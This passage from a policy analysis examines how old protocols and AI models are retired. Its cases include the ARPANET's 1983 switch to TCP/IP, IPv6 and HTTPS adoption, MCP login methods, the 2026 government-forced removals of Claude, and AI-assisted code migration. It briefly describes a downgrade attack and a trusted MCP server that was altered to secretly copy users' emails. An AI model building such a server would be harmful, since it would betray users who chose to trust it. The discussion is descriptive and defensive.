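It is best to stop new adoption first because, as Thaler warns, people may keep installing the old mechanism during the overlap, which makes it harder to remove. The overlap also weakens security because an attacker can choose the weaker of the two methods, or pretend not to understand the stronger one so that the other side falls back to the weaker one.

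A plan needs a rule for when each step ends. The rule can set a date, as American regulators did when they chose 12 June 2009 for the end of analogue television. Or it can set a level of use, such as removing the old login method once fewer than 1% of logins depend on it. Thaler thinks that nobody can impose a timetable on an uncoordinated change across the whole internet, so a level of use is often more practical. But someone has to measure it, and MCP's maintainers have no shared usage data. The large AI companies would have to publish the share of their connections that still use the old method.

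Some transitions do not include retiring the old version. The designers of HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, never intended to retire its predecessor. Keeping an old version in use does little harm when it is only slower, but it is a poor outcome when the old version is an insecure login method.

### The ARPANET's change of protocol in 1983

The best-known fast transition took place on the ARPANET, the American defence research network from which the internet grew, when it replaced its original protocol, NCP, with TCP/IP. One authority set the date for the switch, 1 January 1983, but the change began years earlier and continued for months afterwards. It is still usually described as a "flag day", on which the whole network switched at once.

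*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) required every new host (a computer connected to the network) to use only TCP/IP. Existing hosts had to begin converting from NCP by January 1982 and finish within the year. In the meantime, relay machines running both protocols would connect hosts that had no protocol in common.

Postel worried that the relays would be overloaded. He estimated their load by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, since only those pairs needed a relay. If the 200 existing hosts had split evenly between the protocols, the load would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. He expected most hosts to run both protocols for a while, so they would not need a relay. He forecast that the load would peak at 85 × 45 = 3,825 in September 1982. Postel called the calculation speculative, but it shows why supporting both protocols during the transition is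 worth the extra work. Supporting both of MCP's login methods is also worth the extra work, because a server that accepts both can serve every client.

Vint Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP, spent almost five years getting programmers to write versions of it for as many operating systems as possible, and pressed for a mandate only once those versions existed. Cerf (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, recalls that the network's managers could block NCP inside the network, and did so twice during 1982 to prove it. BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority* describes a four-hour test on 1 October, when the switching machines rejected NCP messages and returned a notice that communication was "administratively prohibited". Sites that had ignored the plan lost their connection for an afternoon. The tests made the deadline credible and gave sites a chance to find forgotten dependencies while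 the managers could still restore NCP.

Even then, the managers exempted some hosts from the midnight cutoff. Fidelman (2013), in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, quotes Andy Malis, who wrote the code that dropped NCP messages and allowed these exemptions. According to BTW Media, a list published on 13 January had 44 exempted entries, nearly all with an end date, the latest being 1 May. In a survey at the start of February, 183 of 328 listed addresses accepted a remote login over TCP. This proportion does not measure compliance, because some of the other machines were switched off and many addresses belonged to networks outside the ARPANET.

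The ARPANET had about 250 hosts, and all their traffic passed through machines that one agency controlled. Nobody controls the open internet's MCP traffic in this way. The operator of a furniture marketplace does have such control over its own members, and a few AI companies come close to it over public servers. If OpenAI and Anthropic refused the old login method in their products, the owner of a server that still used it could lose a large share of its users. The companies could also copy the trial shut-offs by refusing the old method for four hours on an announced day, some months before refusing it for good.

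### Retrofits that took decades

Most changes to the internet since 1983 have had no such authority behind them. Bucknall and colleagues compare four changes that took far longer, although the technology worked each time.

| Retrofit | What it adds | Standardised | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | A vastly larger supply of internet addresses | 1998 | About half of Google's users in 2026 |
| HTTPS | Encryption of web traffic | 2000 | Half of the most popular websites still lacked it by default in 2017, but it is now widespread |
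| DNSSEC | Proof that the internet's directory of names has not been forged | 2005 | Below 10% |
| RPKI | Checks on the routes that networks announce to one another | 2012 | About 50% |

Even the figure for IPv6 adoption depends on what people count. Ford (2026) reports that 50.10% of users reached Google over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the share had passed half in 18 years of measurement. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* cites a worldwide estimate of 43% from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, notes that IPv6 carried only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. A regulator tracking the replacement of an agent protocol will have the same difficulty, because the shares of users, servers and messages that have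 moved may differ.

Bucknall and colleagues sort the obstacles into two kinds. Practical obstacles are the work and expense of making the change, including keeping older systems running. Economic obstacles arise when the change is manageable but those who would have to make it gain too little from it. The benefit may go to others, or it may appear only after many others have changed too.

The obstacles to IPv6 adoption were mainly economic. A machine with only a new address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an old address, so early adopters had to pay for both systems. They gained almost nothing, since everyone they wanted to reach was already on the old one. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one old address, which solved each company's shortage and left it with less reason to move. According to Thaler, tax incentives in South Korea and Japan and mandates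 in Belgium and Singapore did little to help. Adoption rose significantly only some years after several regions had run out of old addresses.

An agreement among competitors did help the move to IPv6. A website that switched on IPv6 before its rivals risked losing visitors to them if something broke. On World IPv6 Day, many large companies switched it on together, planning to switch it off that night. Some found no problems and left it on.

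Changing defaults can also bring about adoption that persuasion cannot. Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets network equipment signal that it is overloaded without discarding data, failed when first introduced because it made some home routers crash. In the late 2000s, the makers of Linux and Windows servers set them to use it by default whenever a client requested it. This carried little risk because hardly any clients did. Thaler reports that support among the million most popular web servers rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 65% in late 2014, with little effort from their owners.

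HTTPS faced both kinds of obstacle. Certificates were expensive and hard to install, and owners of small websites lost little by going without them. Bucknall and colleagues credit its eventual success to three changes. The service Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and easy to get, browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites, and the American government required encryption on all federal websites.

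### Adding authentication to MCP

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes what they may do. MCP's maintainers added an optional standard for authorisation four months after its launch. They began this retrofit much earlier than the internet's engineers did, but they have still run into both kinds of obstacle.

In practice, many developers could not implement the first login method correctly. With its replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, a client publishes a description of itself at a web address for the server to read, but the old method remains as a fallback.

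The economic obstacle would remain even if the new method were easy to install. Suppose that replacing the old login method would cost a castor supplier £2,000 and prevent £10,000 of expected losses, of which £500 would fall on the supplier and £9,500 on customers whose accounts criminals had taken over. The supplier will not replace the old method, although doing so would bring a net gain of £8,000 overall. A free tool that cut the cost of the work to £400 would change its decision, and so would a rule that made the supplier compensate the customers, even without the tool.

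Bucknall and colleagues suggest equivalents of all three changes that spread HTTPS. Developers could offer free, automatic scanning and certification of MCP servers, the official kits could warn users before an agent connects to an unverified server, and governments or large companies could require certification for critical servers. The warning seems the most promising first step, because a handful of people maintain the kits and thousands of companies would receive the change with their next update. But users may learn to click through warnings that appear too often, so warnings would work best once most servers had been certified.

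Better authentication would not stop every attack. The developer of an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark published 15 versions that people came to trust, then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. A login check would not have prevented this, because the users had chosen to connect to that server.

The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic over MCP's start-up commands involved both obstacles too. They disagreed about who should provide the safeguard, and an update to MCP's security policy later confirmed Anthropic's position that application developers should. The proposed remedy of launching only verified servers would have required every server of this type to be verified at the same time, which is a fair reason to reject it in that form. But the maintainers could introduce verification in steps, first as an option, then with a warning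 about unverified servers, and finally as a requirement. Server owners would still have to do work that mainly protects other people, and each year there will be more owners to persuade.

### Two forced removals of Claude

In 2026 the US government twice forced users to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. These cases are the closest thing to an experiment on how hard it is to remove a model already in use.

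AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within hours of receiving an export-control directive on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) explains that this included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

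This is strong evidence that a government can quickly withdraw a model that runs on one company's computers. It is weak evidence about how hard it is for customers to switch models, because Fable 5 had been on general release for less than a week and only a limited group had access to Mythos 5. Few customers could have built much on either, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. The episode also shows why attribution matters for later control. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users the order covered, so it had to cut off all of them.

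The second removal involved a model that the Pentagon had come to depend on. Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks and was part of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that the military uses to analyse intelligence. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. During the dispute, an official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

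According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who delayed replacing Claude, and others who prepared to return to it because they expected the dispute to end. The ARPANET's managers had dealt with similar doubts about a required change by switching off the old protocol for a few hours.

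Users in the department thought that replacing Claude completely could take up to 18 months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* attributes most of that time to retraining tools, rebuilding connections to other systems and checking that everything still worked. The change took about seven months from the designation, one more than the order allowed. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the work on Maven had moved months before. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as expecting to finish by the end of the month. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

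Several models took Claude's place at the Pentagon. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview in which Palantir's technology chief named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications for the Pentagon now choose among them.

It is less clear what broke. Sankar said the change had no operational impact, and Michael said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men had reasons to present the change as a success, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael was defending his department's decision. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the press reports they cite for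 the Pentagon's difficulties date from March, when the work of replacing Claude had barely begun. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is little evidence about the replacement models.

Seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the response time in Collingridge's sense, for a large organisation with strict security rules and a strong wish to finish. None of these officials gave a figure for the control cost. Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it, and Collingridge would have approved of that conclusion.

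The Pentagon could make this change without the consent of its allies or its suppliers' customers. Replacing a protocol is a different task.

| | Replacing a model | Replacing a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to change | The organisation that uses it and its software suppliers | Everyone who exchanges messages through it |
| How to do it gradually | Move one task at a time | Support both protocols, or translate between them |
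| What may go wrong | The new model behaves differently in ways that nobody has listed | Partners fall out of contact or read the same message differently |
| How to check the result | Give both models the same tasks and compare | Test with each partner |

A protocol also has no central computer that its owner can switch off. If MCP's maintainers deleted the specification, the chair maker's connections would keep working. Developers of open-weight models such as Nemotron similarly cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. A regulator who expects to remove a dangerous model as quickly as the government removed Fable 5 needs to know whether the model's weights have been publicly released.

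### What AI can do for a migration

AI may make entrenched systems easier to change. Rewriting software is a large part of the work in most technical transitions, and agents now do it cheaply. Pattison and colleagues, citing Marro and Torr (2025), suggest that agents could also make services work together from the user's side, without waiting for the companies that run them. The chair maker's agent could read a supplier's old interface, write an adapter for a new protocol and transfer the order history. If every company could do this for a few pounds, the number of systems built on a protocol would be much less of an obstacle to changing it.

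Results from large companies support part of this argument. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model generated 69% of the 93,574 edits, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. Airbnb reported in 2025 that it had converted about 3,500 test files to a new testing tool in six weeks, a job its engineers had expected to take a year and a half. Both projects used models much weaker than today's, so the time saved should now be greater.

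Both also took place inside a single company, which owned the code and could order the change. This is the singular governance that Reid and colleagues describe, under which transitions were already easiest. Changing a protocol used between companies involves further work that faster programming does not remove.

Some of this work is verification. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) argues that as machines write more of the code, engineers' work shifts towards specifying what a system should do and checking that it does so. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but a hypothetical example shows why it matters. Suppose that moving one connection takes 30 hours of writing code and 10 hours of checking it with the supplier. If agents reduce the writing to 3 hours, the total falls from 40 hours to 13. Further progress in programming could then save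 at most 3 more hours, because the checking would still take 10.

Agents can also help with the checking. The chair maker could have an agent replay last year's orders through the old and new connections and report every difference. This would catch most errors in ordinary orders, but would miss errors in situations that did not arise last year. If the same model wrote both the new connection and its tests, it may have made the same mistake in both.

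Differences in meaning are the hardest to check. Thaler, writing in 2017 about conventional software, observes that engineers can often translate differences in message format seamlessly, but differences in meaning "almost never". A language model is much better than such software at working out from past invoices that a supplier probably means working days when it writes "30 days". But the supplier has not agreed to that reading, and if a payment is late, a court will ask what the two companies agreed.

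Translation could do more for coordination. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms that would all prefer protocol B but use A, a firm that moves alone loses contact with the others, and its benefit falls from 180 units to about 100. If an AI translator lets it keep a share *x* of the 100 units it gains from that contact, moving alone is worth 100 + 100*x*, which is more than 180 if *x* is above 0.8. With a translator that preserves 90% of the benefit of contact, the first firm gains 10 units, before the cost of the work, without waiting for the others. This is the best reason to think that AI weakens lock-in, and it depends more on the translator's quality than on its price. Even a free translator would leave every firm where it is if it preserved only 70% of that benefit.

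Companies' interests are harder to overcome. Cheaper programming can remove some economic obstacles, as when a free tool leads the castor supplier to replace its login method for £400, but it gives a company that profits from its customers' difficulty in leaving no reason to change. Pattison and colleagues report that as technical barriers against agents fail, platforms are turning to contracts and threats. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times have restricted automated access in their terms of service, and the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with such agents. An agent may therefore be able to copy the chair maker's records out of a marketplace but have no right to do so.

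Good translation can also keep an old system in use. Sharing old internet addresses among many devices was a cheap and useful fix, and it helped delay IPv6 for years. An AI adapter could similarly prolong the use of MCP's old login method by letting new clients connect to servers whose owners never update them. In 2002, the Internet Architecture Board recommended that short-term workarounds for address sharing come with an exit plan. Agent adapters could have one too. For example, a marketplace could offer its members a free translator for two years, then charge a fee that rises as the closing date approaches. It could also publish the number of orders that still pass through the translator each month.
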